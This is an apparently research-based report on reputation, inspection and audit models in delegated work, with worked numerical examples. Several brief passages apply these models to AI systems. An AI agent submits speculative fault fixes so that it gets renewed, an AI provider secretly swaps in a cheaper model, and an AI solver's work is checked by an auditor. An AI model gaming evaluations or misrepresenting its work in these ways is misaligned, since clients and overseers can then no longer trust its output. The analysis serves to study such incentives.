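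Workers keep making an effort if their ability keeps changing, because clients then never finish learning how able they are. Suppose ability shifts a little each week, and the variance of these shifts is 1% of the variance of weekly luck. In the long run, an extra dollar of output then earns the worker 46 cents in later pay. If the shifts have 10% of the variance of luck, it earns 71 cents. An AI agent's ability also shifts when its operator often changes the underlying model, which gives the operator a lasting reason to impress clients.

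Whether reputation motivates workers at the start depends on how much ability is worth without effort. Wolitzky's MIT lecture slides, *Reputation in Markets* (2024), contrast Holmström's model with Mailath and Samuelson's (2001). In Holmström's model, able workers remain more productive after they stop trying, so it is worth working to look able. In Mailath and Samuelson's, an able firm that makes no effort is no better than an inept one. Clients won't pay extra for an established firm that has stopped trying, so a new firm gains nothing by becoming established and makes no effort either. High effort can last if it is not too burdensome and firms occasionally switch between able and inept without clients noticing.

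Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn (2009) found in *Reputation for Quality* that a firm's incentive to invest in quality also depends on the kind of news that reaches clients. If clients learn mainly from breakthroughs, firms with poor reputations invest and those with good reputations stop investing. The pattern reverses if clients learn mainly from breakdowns. Routine work like the price report is closer to the breakdown case, because most reports pass and a rejection is much more informative than an acceptance. Workers whom clients already doubt are therefore the most likely to stop trying.

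### The honest mechanic

In all these models, the worker builds a reputation by doing what the client wants, even if that reputation doesn't last. In *Bad Reputation*, Ely and Välimäki (2003) model a market where the worker's wish to look good eliminates all the gains the two sides could have made.

In the model Wolitzky sets out, a car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. Suppose the right repair gains the motorist $100 and the wrong one loses the motorist $150. A bad mechanic always replaces the engine. A good mechanic cares about the motorist's gains and losses as if they were the mechanic's own. Each motorist visits the mechanic once and knows which repairs earlier motorists got, but not which ones they needed.

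Suppose motorists think there is a 1% chance that a mechanic is bad. A good mechanic who always chooses the right repair replaces half of the engines, so each replacement doubles the odds that the mechanic is bad. Motorists will hire the mechanic as long as they think that chance is at most 80%. After eight replacements in a row, the chance is 72%, and after nine it would be 84%.

Suppose a good mechanic has replaced eight engines in a row, and the ninth car also needs a new engine. If the mechanic replaces it, he gains $100 today but loses all future business. A useless tune-up loses him $150 today but proves that he is good, since a bad mechanic never does tune-ups. With a discount factor of 0.9, the future business is worth $900, so the good mechanic does the tune-up.

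The ninth motorist can work this out too, and stays away. After eight replacements, a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs and a bad one will replace the engine whatever the car needs, and either policy costs the motorist $25 on average. But then the eighth replacement ends the business, so a good mechanic will avoid it, and the eighth motorist stays away as well. The same argument applies to each earlier motorist, back to the first, so nobody ever hires a mechanic everybody believes is 99% likely to be good. With these payoffs, the argument holds for any discount factor above about 0.71.

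The argument assumes that motorists always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, motorists may hire occasionally, but the good mechanic's average payoff still approaches zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. The losses also depend on each motorist coming only once, and so having no reason to take a risk that would mostly inform others. Ely and Välimäki show that the losses can be avoided if everyone has long-run objectives. Adding mechanics committed to the right repair helps only if they are far more common than bad ones.

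Hiding old records doesn't solve the problem well either. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, the market still fails if motorists see a long stretch of recent repairs. If they see a short stretch, the market survives, but only because the record is too short to change anyone's decision.

*How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?* (2002) found that California motorists were 30% more likely to return to a vehicle emission inspection firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. This gives firms a strong reason to pass cars, including some that should fail.

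The price report can create the same problem as the unnecessary tune-up. A careless worker copies last week's figures. In a week when no competitor has changed a price, a careful report is identical to a copied one, and a wholesaler who is already suspicious may end the relationship over it. The careful worker could protect the relationship by inventing a price change.

### When every worker just wants to keep the job

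In *(Bad) reputation in relational contracting*, Deb, Mitchell and Pai (2022) model a client who, unlike the motorists in Ely and Välimäki's model, returns every period and sees how the work turned out. They note that the mechanic's problem would disappear if the motorists could see their past payoffs. In their own model the problem remains, because good work isn't always available.

Suppose a drug company employs a scientist. The scientist knows whether they are good or poor, while the company believes they are good with probability *p*. Each period the company decides whether to keep employing the scientist, at a cost *k*. A good scientist then privately gets a good idea with probability *g*, a risky idea with probability *r*, and otherwise no useful idea. A poor scientist never has a useful idea. Either type can propose a trial in any period, with or without an idea, at no cost to themselves.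 A good idea always succeeds, a risky one succeeds with probability *s*, and a trial without a useful idea always fails.

The company sees a success, a failure or no trial, but never sees the idea itself. It gains 1 from a success and loses *L* from a failure. On average, it loses money on risky ideas. The scientist gets the same benefit from every period of employment, whatever happens in the trials, so both good and poor scientists want only to keep the job.

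Effort plays no part in this, and the scientist gives up nothing by behaving well. If the company knew the scientist was good, it could employ them forever, and the scientist would have no reason to test anything but good ideas. The company's value would be *V* = (*g* − *k*)/(1 − δ), where δ is now the company's discount factor.

The company's simplest way to find out is a trial period of one round, after which it keeps the scientist only if there has been a success. A good scientist will then test risky ideas as well as good ones. Holding back a risky idea means certain dismissal, while testing it might work. The trial period is worth at most

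*p*[(*g* + *rs*)(1 + δ*V*) − *r*(1 − *s*)*L*] − *k*

to the company. Suppose *g* is 0.2, *r* is 0.3, *s* is 0.2, *k* is 0.05 and δ is 0.9. A scientist known to be good is then worth 1.5. The value of the trial period depends heavily on the cost of failure:

| Loss from a failed trial, *L* | When the trial period is worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 1 | If the company is more than 13% sure that the scientist is good |
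| 2 | If it is more than 38% sure |
| 3 | Never |

Deb and colleagues prove that a company facing a loss of 3 can't solve the problem with a different rule, such as allowing more time, forgiving periods without a trial, or dismissing the scientist only for failures. Whenever the one-round trial period isn't worthwhile, the company never employs the scientist, provided that it doesn't end the relationship once a scientist has proved to be good. The company's payoff drops from 1.5 when it is certain that the scientist is good to nothing when it is 99.9% sure. Yet the company that is 99.9% sure would find the trial period worthwhile if a good scientist held back just over a quarter of the risky ideas.

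The proof relies on the scientist eventually reaching a last chance to keep the job. If the company keeps employing a scientist who has no successes, its doubts grow and it must eventually stop, though a patient company can wait longer. Its doubts could level off only if successes became so rare that they no longer covered the cost of employment. So at some point only a success will save the job, and a good scientist will then test a risky idea.

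A poor scientist must also sometimes propose a trial at that point. If only good scientists did, even a failed trial would prove that the scientist was good, so every poor scientist would propose one too. The last chance is therefore worth no more to the company than the one-round trial period. If no trial has succeeded, the company will in some cases be no more confident in the scientist by then than it was at the start. If the trial period wasn't worthwhile at the start, the last chance isn't worthwhile now, and the company won't offer it. Employment depends on a last chance that the company would refuse to give, so it never begins.

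Some waste remains even when the company loses little enough from failures to employ the scientist. In every equilibrium where it does so, good scientists sometimes test risky ideas and poor ones sometimes run hopeless trials.

Bonuses don't help. A bonus for success makes gambling more attractive. At the last chance, the company also can't credibly promise a payment for honestly reporting that there is nothing to test, because it is about to end the relationship and would gain nothing by paying. Making the scientist reimburse the company for failures would work, because a good scientist would then avoid risky ideas. Deb and colleagues suggest stock options as a practical version, provided the scientist shares in the losses as well as the gains.

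The scientist's patience makes no difference, but the company's does. If δ rises from 0.9 to 0.95, the trial period becomes worthwhile even with a loss of 3, as long as the company is more than 18% sure that the scientist is good. The collapse still happens if proposing trials or finding ideas has a small cost, or if a poor scientist has a small chance of succeeding by luck, but these cases need a stronger assumption about how well a scientist does after proving to be good.

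The most important assumption is that a proven scientist keeps some prospect of employment, because that prospect gives the scientist the reason to test risky ideas. The assumption sounds harmless, since ending the relationship once the scientist is proven would waste its most valuable part. If the company instead employs the scientist for three periods and then stops, whatever happens, the scientist can't gain anything by testing a risky idea, so testing only good ones is a best response. The company then earns a modest profit if it is confident enough at the start, but it loses even scientists who have proved themselves.

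A more elaborate arrangement keeps some of the proven scientists. A scientist who succeeds in the first period is employed permanently, one who fails is dismissed, and one who proposes nothing gets a second period. A success in the second period also leads to permanent employment. Otherwise the scientist gets one final period and must then leave, even after a success. For some parameters, the prospect of two more periods makes a good scientist hold back risky ideas in the first. Deb and colleagues compare the final period to the extra year that universities usually give professors who are denied tenure. They also argue that term limits can improve politicians' decisions in the same way, because even a proven politician must leave.

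Their working paper, *Our distrust is very expensive* (2019), recommends the less drastic remedy of committing to several periods at a time. A reader with a year's subscription to a news site can't leave after one dull week, so the site has less reason to publish a doubtful story. The wholesaler could likewise order ten reports before deciding about an eleventh. Judging work in batches averages out luck, as the previous section explained, and here it also frees the worker from having to prove their ability each week.

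This model fits delegated work best when an honest worker sometimes has nothing to deliver. For example, an AI agent that searches a program for faults will sometimes find none worth fixing. If only accepted fixes count towards renewal, the operator gains when the agent submits speculative fixes. The model fits the price report less well, because that worker can do good work every week and the problem is the effort it takes.

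### Rejection ends the learning

Fudenberg and Levine's argument works only if the client sees the worker's conduct even in weeks when the client distrusts the worker, so that good conduct can win the client over. If a distrustful client orders nothing, the client sees no new conduct and has no reason to change their belief about the worker.

The start of this report described two fixed types of worker, a diligent one whose reports pass 90% of the time and a careless one whose reports pass half the time. The wholesaler initially gives a worker a 50% chance of being diligent and stops ordering as soon as that chance falls below 20%. This rule eventually removes every careless worker, but it also permanently removes about one diligent worker in six. Most of those are removed in the first week, when a single rejection lowers the chance from 50% to 17%. A wholesaler who kept ordering would eventually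 identify all of these workers correctly.

A wholesaler who trusts a careless worker will therefore correct the mistake as rejections pile up, but one who drops a diligent worker will get no later reports that could reveal the error. A study of only the workers whom clients kept on will also miss the diligent workers who were dropped.

The rule may still suit the wholesaler. If replacements are plentiful, losing one good worker in six does it little harm, and waiting for more evidence means paying for more stale prices. Most of the loss falls on the rejected worker and on other clients, who would have benefited from a longer record. Checking the work directly, which the next section covers, yields better evidence from each report, but the client still has to order a report to get any evidence.

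### An expert who stops giving advice

The worker can also end the client's learning. In *Endogenous Vindication*, a reworked version of a paper they circulated in 2025, Lukyanov and Vlasova study an expert who must certify a project before a client can carry it out. The expert certifies more projects if the fixed cost of starting one falls, but may stop certifying altogether if the client's cost of effort falls.

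In the model, neither the expert nor the public knows how able the expert is. Able experts judge projects correctly more often. After a favorable judgment, the expert can release or withhold a certificate. If the expert releases it, the client chooses how hard to work on the project. The project succeeds only if it was sound and the client's effort paid off. Everyone sees the outcome, but not the client's effort.

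A client who hardly tried can blame a failure on poor execution, so the failure says little about the expert. If the client worked hard, bad advice is a likelier explanation. Let π be the belief that the expert is able, *e* the client's effort, *q*ᴴ an able expert's accuracy and *p* the accuracy that the public expects on average. After a failure, the belief becomes

π(1 − *eq*ᴴ) / (1 − *ep*).

Suppose able experts are right 90% of the time and less able ones 60%, and the public starts with a 50% belief that an expert is able. A success raises that belief to 60%, whatever the expert's effort. A failure lowers it to 44% if effort is 0.5, and to 35% if effort is 0.8.

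The expert cares about the client's profit but also earns a living from routine work, which pays more when the expert's reputation is better. Issuing a certificate therefore puts the expert's future income at risk. When effort is less demanding, projects are more profitable but failures are more damaging. If the expert dislikes risk enough and cares enough about the routine income, the second effect is larger and the expert stays silent. The public learns nothing from this silence, so the expert faces the same choice next time and stays silent again.

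Lukyanov and Vlasova show that this can happen at every discount factor. It can't happen if the client's effort stays the same when the cost of effort falls, which confirms that the change in effort causes it. But their proof allows very strong risk aversion and career concerns, and they claim only that the result is possible, without saying how often it occurs. In their model, the expert also can't insure against lower pay or certify a project after an unfavorable judgment.

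If the public occasionally sees reports of how the expert's routine work turned out, it will eventually learn the expert's ability, but this can be slow. With a 2% chance of a report each period, an expert who begins by withholding certificates will take at least 50 periods on average to allow a first project. Clients never recover the profits they miss in the meantime.

The scientist in Deb and colleagues' model takes on too many projects, while this expert approves too few. The main difference is that a scientist who does nothing loses the job, while an expert who does nothing keeps a routine income that a failure could reduce. A client who wants honest advice has to watch both incentives, because ending the relationship with advisers who stay quiet encourages bad proposals, and making each failure very damaging to their careers can discourage good ones.

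### When AI assistance hides ability

All of this assumes that able workers produce visibly better results, at least on average. *Performance Manipulation* (Qiu, Yu and Xu, 2026) models what happens to that difference when everyone can use AI. In the model, competing workers divide their time between creative effort, which is more productive for abler people, and mechanistic effort, such as writing standard code, which is equally productive for everyone. The client sees only overall performance. The model assumes that AI makes mechanistic effort more productive and doesn't change the productivity of creative effort.

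A simplified version shows the effect. Give each worker ten hours, and let performance be θ ln(1 + *a*) + γ ln(1 + *b*), where *a* and *b* are the hours of creative and mechanistic effort, θ is ability and γ is the strength of AI. Compare a worker of ability 1 with one of ability 2:

| Strength of AI, γ | Creative hours, ability 1 | Creative hours, ability 2 | Gap in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
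| 5 | 1.0 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With weak AI, the more able worker spends more time on creative work and performs noticeably better. With strong AI, both workers spend all their time on mechanistic work and perform equally well, so a client can't tell them apart no matter how many results it sees. Qiu and colleagues prove that their full model has the same three stages. At intermediate strengths, the less able workers become indistinguishable from one another while the most able still stand out.

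Fahn and colleagues showed that AI can make careful work more expensive to sustain. In Qiu and colleagues' model, the client instead loses information about workers' ability. How much this matters depends on why the client wanted that information. If AI lets every worker produce an equally accurate price report, the wholesaler no longer needs to know who is able. But an employer who uses a take-home test to choose people for harder work still needs to know, and can no longer find out from the test.

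Competition worsens the problem because less able workers respond to prizes by adding only mechanistic effort, which Qiu and colleagues call performance manipulation. They recommend larger rewards for the top performers and tasks that depend more on judgment, such as diagnosing a fault in an unfamiliar system. They mention that Google is piloting interviews that assess how well candidates check an AI assistant's answers when using it to debug broken code.

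The evidence comes from Kaggle, a platform for machine learning competitions. A language model counted the creative and mechanistic techniques in about 1,500 programs that contestants had published. In the regressions, expert contestants used roughly 50% more creative techniques than others but about the same number of mechanistic ones, and scored about 4% higher.

These competitions ran from 2010 to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the data are relevant only to the prediction for weak AI. The measure of ability is also questionable, because Kaggle awards expert status for code that other users vote for, and users may simply vote for inventive code. Only about 3% of entries came with published code, and people who publish their code may differ from those who don't.

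The prediction for strong AI depends on AI leaving creative work to people. Qiu and colleagues support this assumption partly with studies from 2023, including one of GPT-4, which are weak evidence about AI in late 2026. If AI does the creative part too, tasks that call for judgment may also stop distinguishing able workers from the rest.

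## When the client can pay to check the work

So far the wholesaler has judged the Friday report by reading it, and has missed many stale prices. The wholesaler could instead pay somebody to look up every price before relying on the report. This check is worth its cost only for some reports, and the worker can often guess which ones.

### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose the wholesaler gains $60, after the fee, by relying on a report with current prices, loses $240 by relying on one with stale prices, and gets nothing by rejecting a report. A check costs $12 and shows for certain whether the prices are current. Let *p* be the probability the wholesaler assigns, before any check, to the prices being current. Relying on an unchecked report is worth 60*p* − 240(1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only if *p* is above 80%. With a check, the wholesaler relies only on reports with current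 prices and gets 60*p* − 12 on average.

If the wholesaler would otherwise have relied on the report, the check prevents an average loss of 240(1 − *p*). If the wholesaler would otherwise have rejected it, the check rescues an average gain of 60*p*. With a gain *H*, a loss *L* and a checking cost *k*, a check is worth buying if

*k*/*H* ≤ *p* ≤ 1 − *k*/*L*.

In the example, that means any belief between 20% and 95%. The wholesaler gains the most from checking, $36, at a belief of 80%, where accepting and rejecting without a check are equally good. Above 95%, the wholesaler does better to accept the report unchecked.

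A client can also look at a rough signal, such as the length of an answer, before deciding whether to pay for a closer evaluation. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies this approach for clients who buy answers from an AI provider that can secretly use a cheaper model.

In one of their examples, the rough signal is useless. A good answer is worth 2 to the client and costs the provider 1, and a check costs 1. The client has to pay for both the answer and the check, which leaves it with nothing. Saig and colleagues consider one apparent solution unrealistic, which is to check one answer in a hundred at random and pay 100 for each one that passes. The client would have to keep a promise about how often to check and pay huge sums for a pass. If a checked answer can't earn more than an unchecked one, random checking gains the client nothing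 in this example.

### Why trust brings back the temptation

A wholesaler who is sure that the worker looks up every price wastes $12 by checking. But a worker who knows that nobody will check can save $20 by copying last week's figures. The wholesaler then has a reason to start checking, which gives the worker a reason to be careful again, and the wholesaler a reason to stop checking.

Economists call this the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes its only equilibrium, in which both sides act at random, each at a rate that leaves the other indifferent between its options. Suppose a worker caught with a stale report loses $100 in pay and future work. The wholesaler then checks one report in five (20/100), and the worker sends a stale one 5% of the time (12/240).

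If the worker stood to lose $200 instead, the wholesaler would check only one report in ten, and 5% of reports would still be stale. This result is known as the paradox of penalties. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) derives it for an AI system that solves tasks and another that audits the solutions. It also cites laboratory experiments in which people did inspect less when penalties rose, but offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts.

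A wholesaler who could credibly promise to check slightly more than one report in five would get careful work every week. The checks would cost about $2.40 a week and leave the wholesaler with $57.60, compared with $45 in the inspection game. The promise is hard to keep because every check confirms what the wholesaler already knows. Paying someone else to inspect can make the promise more credible, although the inspector and the worker might collude.

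In this game, the share of stale reports depends on the wholesaler's costs. If a check cost $6 instead of $12, only 2.5% would be stale. In longer relationships, cheaper checks don't always improve the work.

### Less work for the same pay

In *Trust with Evidence* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026), the client can dismiss the worker or lighten their workload, as well as check the work. In the paper's example, an immigration authority employs a visa officer on a fixed wage. For each application, the officer can either investigate whether the applicant qualifies or guess. The authority learns whether a decision was right only if it pays for an audit, which reveals whether the officer investigated and what they found. The authority can't commit to future audits.

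If an officer has no preference between approving and refusing, and loses the job when an audit shows skipped work, the incentive condition has the same form as for the Friday report. It is *c* ≤ δ*vu*, where *v* is now the chance of an audit and *u* is the value of the job after passing one. The authority can therefore audit less often if it makes passing an audit more valuable, for example by letting the officer work less afterwards for the same wage.

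Suppose the wage is $40, the work costs the officer $20 and δ is 0.9. The authority promises that after a certain number of passed audits the officer can stop working and keep the wage. The audit rate it needs then falls as the officer gets closer to that point:

| Audits the officer still has to pass | Chance of an audit in each period |
|---|---|
| No such promise | 11.1% |
| 4 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 9.7% |
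| 2 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 5.6% |

Ahmadzadeh calls this snowballing. A single promise saves on audits in every period until the authority has to honor it. The authority bears the cost of an idle officer only then. Requiring more passed audits postpones that cost and adds periods of savings. However cheap audits are, the savings exceed the cost if the authority requires enough passed audits.

They may exceed it by very little, though. Suppose a correct decision is worth $60 to the authority and an idle officer is right half the time. If an audit costs $120, the best promise of this kind takes effect after three passed audits. The authority gains about $16 in total from making the promise, and its long-run audit bill without the promise would be $133. If an audit costs $30, the promise is worthwhile only after at least nine passed audits, which take about 95 periods, and the authority gains about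 three cents.

The authority also can't credibly promise to let an officer stop working altogether, because it would rather dismiss one who never works. Trusted officers in Ahmadzadeh's full model therefore still work some of the time. He proves that the authority's best arrangement reduces workload to some degree, however much an audit costs.

The authority lightens the workload of officers who do their job, or dismisses them, only because their wage is fixed. If it could pay bonuses, it would do neither. A lighter workload is a reward only if pay stays the same. A freelancer paid per report loses income when orders fall, so a client can cut orders as a milder sanction than termination. Likewise, an AI agent's operator gains from a lighter workload under a flat monthly fee but loses income if it charges per task.

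The officer may also prefer one decision, such as refusing applicants. The authority then audits refusals more often than approvals. Once it trusts the officer enough to stop auditing approvals, each approval raises its trust further and each unaudited refusal lowers it. If the officer's preference is strong relative to the effort the work takes, the authority can end up dismissing the officer after a long run of unaudited refusals, even if every refusal was correct. If the preference is weaker, the authority has to audit both kinds of decision to make sure the officer works, and it never dismisses an officer who does.

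### Cycles of trust and inspection

*The Tension between Trust and Oversight in Long-term Relationships* (Achim and Knoepfle, 2025) considers quality that persists, such as safety standards at an overseas supplier, whereas the visa officer starts afresh with each application. Quality is either good or bad, and occasional shocks reset it. The more effort the supplier is making when a shock arrives, the more likely the new quality is to be good. The client learns the quality only by paying for an inspection. It can't fine the supplier or commit to future inspections, and it buys whenever it believes the probability of good quality exceeds *L*/(*H* + *L*), which is 80% with the wholesaler's figures.

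After a passed inspection, the client knows that quality is good and has no reason to inspect again soon. The supplier then makes no effort. Effort benefits the supplier only if quality is still good at the next inspection, and another shock may undo it before then, so the incentive to make an effort grows as the inspection approaches. If effort were worthwhile at the start of this period, the supplier would keep making it, the client's trust would rise, and the client would never inspect, which would leave the supplier with no reason to make the effort.

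Trust therefore declines. If shocks arrive once a year on average, the client's belief that quality is good falls from 100% to 90% in five and a half weeks, and to 80% in less than twelve. Before this belief falls low enough for the client to stop buying, the client starts inspecting at random and the supplier starts making some effort.

If the supplier fails an inspection, the client stops buying. The client may expect the supplier to work hard to recover, in which case it inspects again after a fixed time, giving the supplier a reason to work hard. Or it may expect no improvement and never inspect again, which leaves the supplier no reason to improve. Either expectation is self-fulfilling. Unlike the wholesaler who learned nothing more about a rejected worker, this client can inspect without buying, but it will do so only if it thinks the supplier has probably improved.

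Recovery is quicker when a supplier can announce an improvement, because the client can inspect immediately and catch a false announcement. Reassurance from a supplier the client still trusts is useless, because every such supplier would offer it to delay the next inspection.

Achim and Knoepfle find that cheaper inspections tend to increase effort, but can also eliminate it. The supplier values the relationship partly for the time it spends selling without inspections. If inspections become cheaper, the client inspects sooner, which shortens that time. A supplier that only just found the relationship worth the effort may then stop making any effort. Achim and Knoepfle prove this for the case in which a failed inspection ends the relationship for good.

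In the model, the client doesn't notice the consequences of bad quality between inspections. This assumption is plausible for working conditions in a distant factory, but less so for the Friday report, because the wholesaler uses the prices every week.

### How cheaper audits can reduce the work delivered

Ablyatifov and Lukyanov (2026), in *Reputation and Delegated Public Spending*, find another way cheaper checks can reduce the work done. In their model, a grant administrator advances money to an agency each period. A committed agency always carries out the project, while a strategic one can pocket the money. The administrator can refuse funding, fund the project without an audit, or fund it under an audit program that inspects a fixed share of projects and makes no mistakes. The agency knows whether the program applies before it decides whether to carry out the project.

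Suppose a project is worth $100,000 and costs $50,000 to fund. The audit program costs $20,000 per project and inspects half of the projects, and the discount factor is 0.9. By the same reasoning as for the Friday report, the program is worth its cost until the administrator is 80% sure that the agency is committed. If the administrator is 50% sure at the start, the agency gets only audited funding until its first inspection. If the inspection shows that the agency pocketed the money, it never gets another grant. If the inspection shows that it carried out the project, the administrator's belief rises to exactly 80%.

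At 80%, the administrator funds about 22% of projects, chosen at random, without an audit. A strategic agency keeps the advances for those projects without doing the work, and carries out all the audited ones. Its audits are always clean, just like a committed agency's, so the administrator never finds out which kind it is funding.

Now suppose the program's cost falls to $10,000. It is then worth using until the administrator is 90% sure, so a clean first inspection has to be more convincing. For that, strategic agencies must pass it less often. In equilibrium, they carry out the first inspected project 11% of the time instead of 25%. In the long run, the two costs compare as follows for every 100 agencies that started at 50%:

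| Per period | Program costs $20,000 | Program costs $10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Agencies still funded | 62.5 | 55.6 |
| Projects carried out | 59.7 | 54.3 |
| Advances pocketed | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| Administrator's net gain | $1.88 million | $2.22 million |

When audits are cheaper, the public loses projects worth about $540,000 per period. The administrator saves the same amount on audits and another $347,000 on advances it no longer makes, so it gains overall. Most of the agencies it drops would have carried out most of their projects, but only if it paid to audit them.

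The comparison leaves out agencies that get funding only because audits are cheaper. The minimum reputation for funding falls from 24% to 19%, so agencies between those levels now deliver some projects instead of none. Better detection at the same cost has a different effect from cheaper audits. If the $20,000 program inspected 80% of projects instead of 50%, the number of projects carried out would rise from 59.7 to 60.8, because strategic agencies would need fewer unaudited advances to make it worthwhile to behave well under audit.

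The result that cheaper audits lead to more stealing is fragile. Before its first inspection, a strategic agency is indifferent between stealing and behaving honestly at either audit cost, so cheaper audits don't make stealing more tempting. It steals more often only because the equilibrium requires a particular mix of the two. Ablyatifov and Lukyanov prove that this equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one, and it breaks down if audits sometimes wrongly find that an honest agency stole.

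### When the worker delegates to an AI

The worker who prepares the Friday report can become a client by asking an AI to collect the prices and deciding how carefully to check them. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. The worker can do a task by hand, pass on the AI's output unchecked, or check it and redo the task after finding an error. The employer judges the worker only by whether the task succeeds.

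In their main example, the worker succeeds 75% of the time by hand and the AI 65% of the time. The difference between success and failure is worth 14 units to the worker and 26 to the employer. Checking costs the worker up to 1 unit, depending on effort, and the employer bears 30% of the worker's costs. With these figures, four workers would behave as follows:

| Cost of doing the task by hand | AI errors the worker would catch at full effort | What the worker does | Success rate | Value to the employer, without AI and with it |
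|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 17% | Uses the AI, never checks | 65% | 7.05, then 4.90 |
| 1 | 41.2% | Works by hand | 75% | 7.20, then 7.20 |
| 1 | 41.9% | Uses the AI and checks | 74.3% | 7.20, then 7.05 |
| 1 | 67% | Uses the AI and checks | 81.1% | 7.20, then 8.78 |

The two workers in the middle are almost equally good at spotting errors, yet one does everything by hand and the other gives every task to the AI. Each delegated task brings the same expected gain or loss, so if delegating one task is even slightly profitable, delegating all of them is too. If delegation gets harder as the worker does more of it, the switch becomes gradual.

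A better AI can make results worse for the same reason. One example is a worker whose cost of working by hand is 1 and who can hardly spot AI errors. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time, this worker does the task by hand and succeeds 75% of the time. If the AI improves to 70%, the worker hands it the task, and the success rate drops to 70%.

Judging only outcomes can reward too little checking because the worker does all the work of checking but gets only part of the benefit. The worker who never checks still gets full credit for the 65% of tasks the AI gets right, and the employer can't tell those from carefully checked work. If this worker had the employer's full stake of 26 units in the result, they would do the task by hand.

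Huang and colleagues suggest paying for checking where the employer can observe it. With a reward that covers a fifth of the cost of checking, workers whose cost of working by hand is 1.5 would start to check if they could catch at least 20% of AI errors at full effort, rather than the 24% needed without the reward. The worker who could catch 17% still wouldn't check. Paying for visible signs of checking also risks the problem Holmström described with measurable tasks, since a worker can open every competitor's website without comparing any prices.

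Huang and colleagues use one clinician's diagnoses of 38 patients to show how data could feed into the model. The clinician matched the experts on every finding in 17 cases working alone and in 15 with AI assistance, while the AI alone did so in 14. Assistance cut the time per case by about a third. This fits the idea that workers trade some accuracy for speed, but a difference of two cases could easily be chance, and Huang and colleagues don't present it as a test of the model. The model covers only a single task, so it leaves out the possibility that workers who stop doing a task by hand get worse at spotting mistakes in it. Huang and colleagues list this as a subject for future work.

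## When a rejected worker can return under a new name

In the cases so far, a rejected worker loses all future income from the relationship. But a wholesaler who drops a careless worker may hire the same person next week under another name. Klein and Leffler assumed this could not happen. Returning under a new name takes a few minutes online, and an AI agent's operator can automate it.

### What a new name does to the threat

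Suppose a worker who loses the job can immediately get an equally good one by paying a restart cost *K*. This covers whatever the change of name takes, such as a registration fee or new documents. Losing the job now costs the worker only *K*, not the job's full value *V*, so checking the prices pays only if

*c* ≤ δ(*q*₁ − *q*₀)*K*.

Pay no longer appears in the condition, because a worker who returns under a new name also collects any raise the client offers. With δ and *q*₁ still at 0.9, *K* has to reach the same minimum as the job's value did before: 2.8 times the cost of checking if half of careless reports pass, and 11.1 times if 80% do. If checking costs $20, the minimum is about $56 or $222. If a new name costs nothing, no wage will make the worker check the prices.

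The job must also be worth at least *K* to the worker. Otherwise, a dismissed worker won't come back and loses only *V*, as before. Careful workers lose the job through bad luck one week in ten, and they too must pay *K* to return. With *K* at its minimum, the lowest pay that brings them back is $30.56 or $62.22 per report, the same as when dismissal was final. The restart cost therefore restores the threat of dismissal but doesn't reduce what the client spends on careful work, unless the client collects *K*.

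### Why clients distrust newcomers

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) asked how much cooperation can survive when people can change names freely. In their model, a large population pairs off at random each period. If both players in a pair cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheater gets 2 and the other loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. Some players leave each period and newcomers replace them. A cheater who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

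When names are fixed, players can punish anyone who cheated in the previous period by refusing to cooperate with them. This fails when players can change names freely, because a cheater can return under a new one. Everyone could instead threaten to stop cooperating permanently after a single act of cheating, but then one typing error or one vandal would end cooperation for the whole community.

Under a more robust convention, newcomers cooperate even though established players sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the players leave each period, established players have to cheat newcomers in about 58% of periods. An honest newcomer loses about 1.05 on average in the first period, slightly more than a period of cooperation is worth, and recovers half of it later by cheating later newcomers. The average payoff falls by about 5%.

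Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population with occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does noticeably better than one that puts newcomers at a disadvantage. Established players must be enough better off than newcomers that nobody wants to cheat and start again under a new name. Since nobody can tell a returning cheat from an honest newcomer, both must face the disadvantage. The least wasteful way to impose it is to let established players gain what newcomers lose. People trading Magic cards online did something similar by requiring the trader without a reputation to send their cards first.

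The wholesaler could put new names on probation. Suppose a new name spends some weeks on small jobs that the wholesaler can check completely and that pay only enough to cover the effort. After that, it gets the regular order. If half of careless reports pass, the lowest pay for the regular report depends on the length of the probation:

| Weeks of probation | Lowest pay per regular report |
|---|---|
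| 1 | $80.56 |
| 4 | $41.15 |
| 10 | $33.53 |
| No return possible | $30.56 |

With probation, raising pay again discourages cheating, because a worker who changes names misses several weeks of the higher pay. But at each of these rates, probation has to cost a returning cheat about $56, so it also costs an honest newcomer about $56 in delayed income.

### When a good reputation makes cheating pay

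In Friedman and Resnick's model, a cheat gains the same amount from every victim. In *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026), the gain grows with the agent's reputation, because clients entrust more money to reputable agents.

They measure reputation with two numbers, each from 0 to 1. The score *F* is the agent's average rating from clients, and the depth *M* is how much evidence supports that rating. In their examples, the volume of business *v* is the square root of *F* × *M*, so an agent with a perfect score but a depth of only 0.01 gets a tenth of the business of a fully established one.

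Each period the agent chooses between honest service and taking the money. Honest service earns a fee *f* on every dollar handled, less the cost of effort, which improves the score. An agent that takes the money keeps a share θ of everything it handles that period, pays a direct restart cost κ and starts again under a new name with volume *v*₀. If reputations change very slowly and a new agent has no reason to steal, honesty pays when

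*fv*/(1 − δ) ≥ θ*v* − κ + δ*fv*₀/(1 − δ).

The left side is the value of collecting fees forever. The right side is the amount stolen, minus the restart cost, plus the fees a beginner earns from the next period on.

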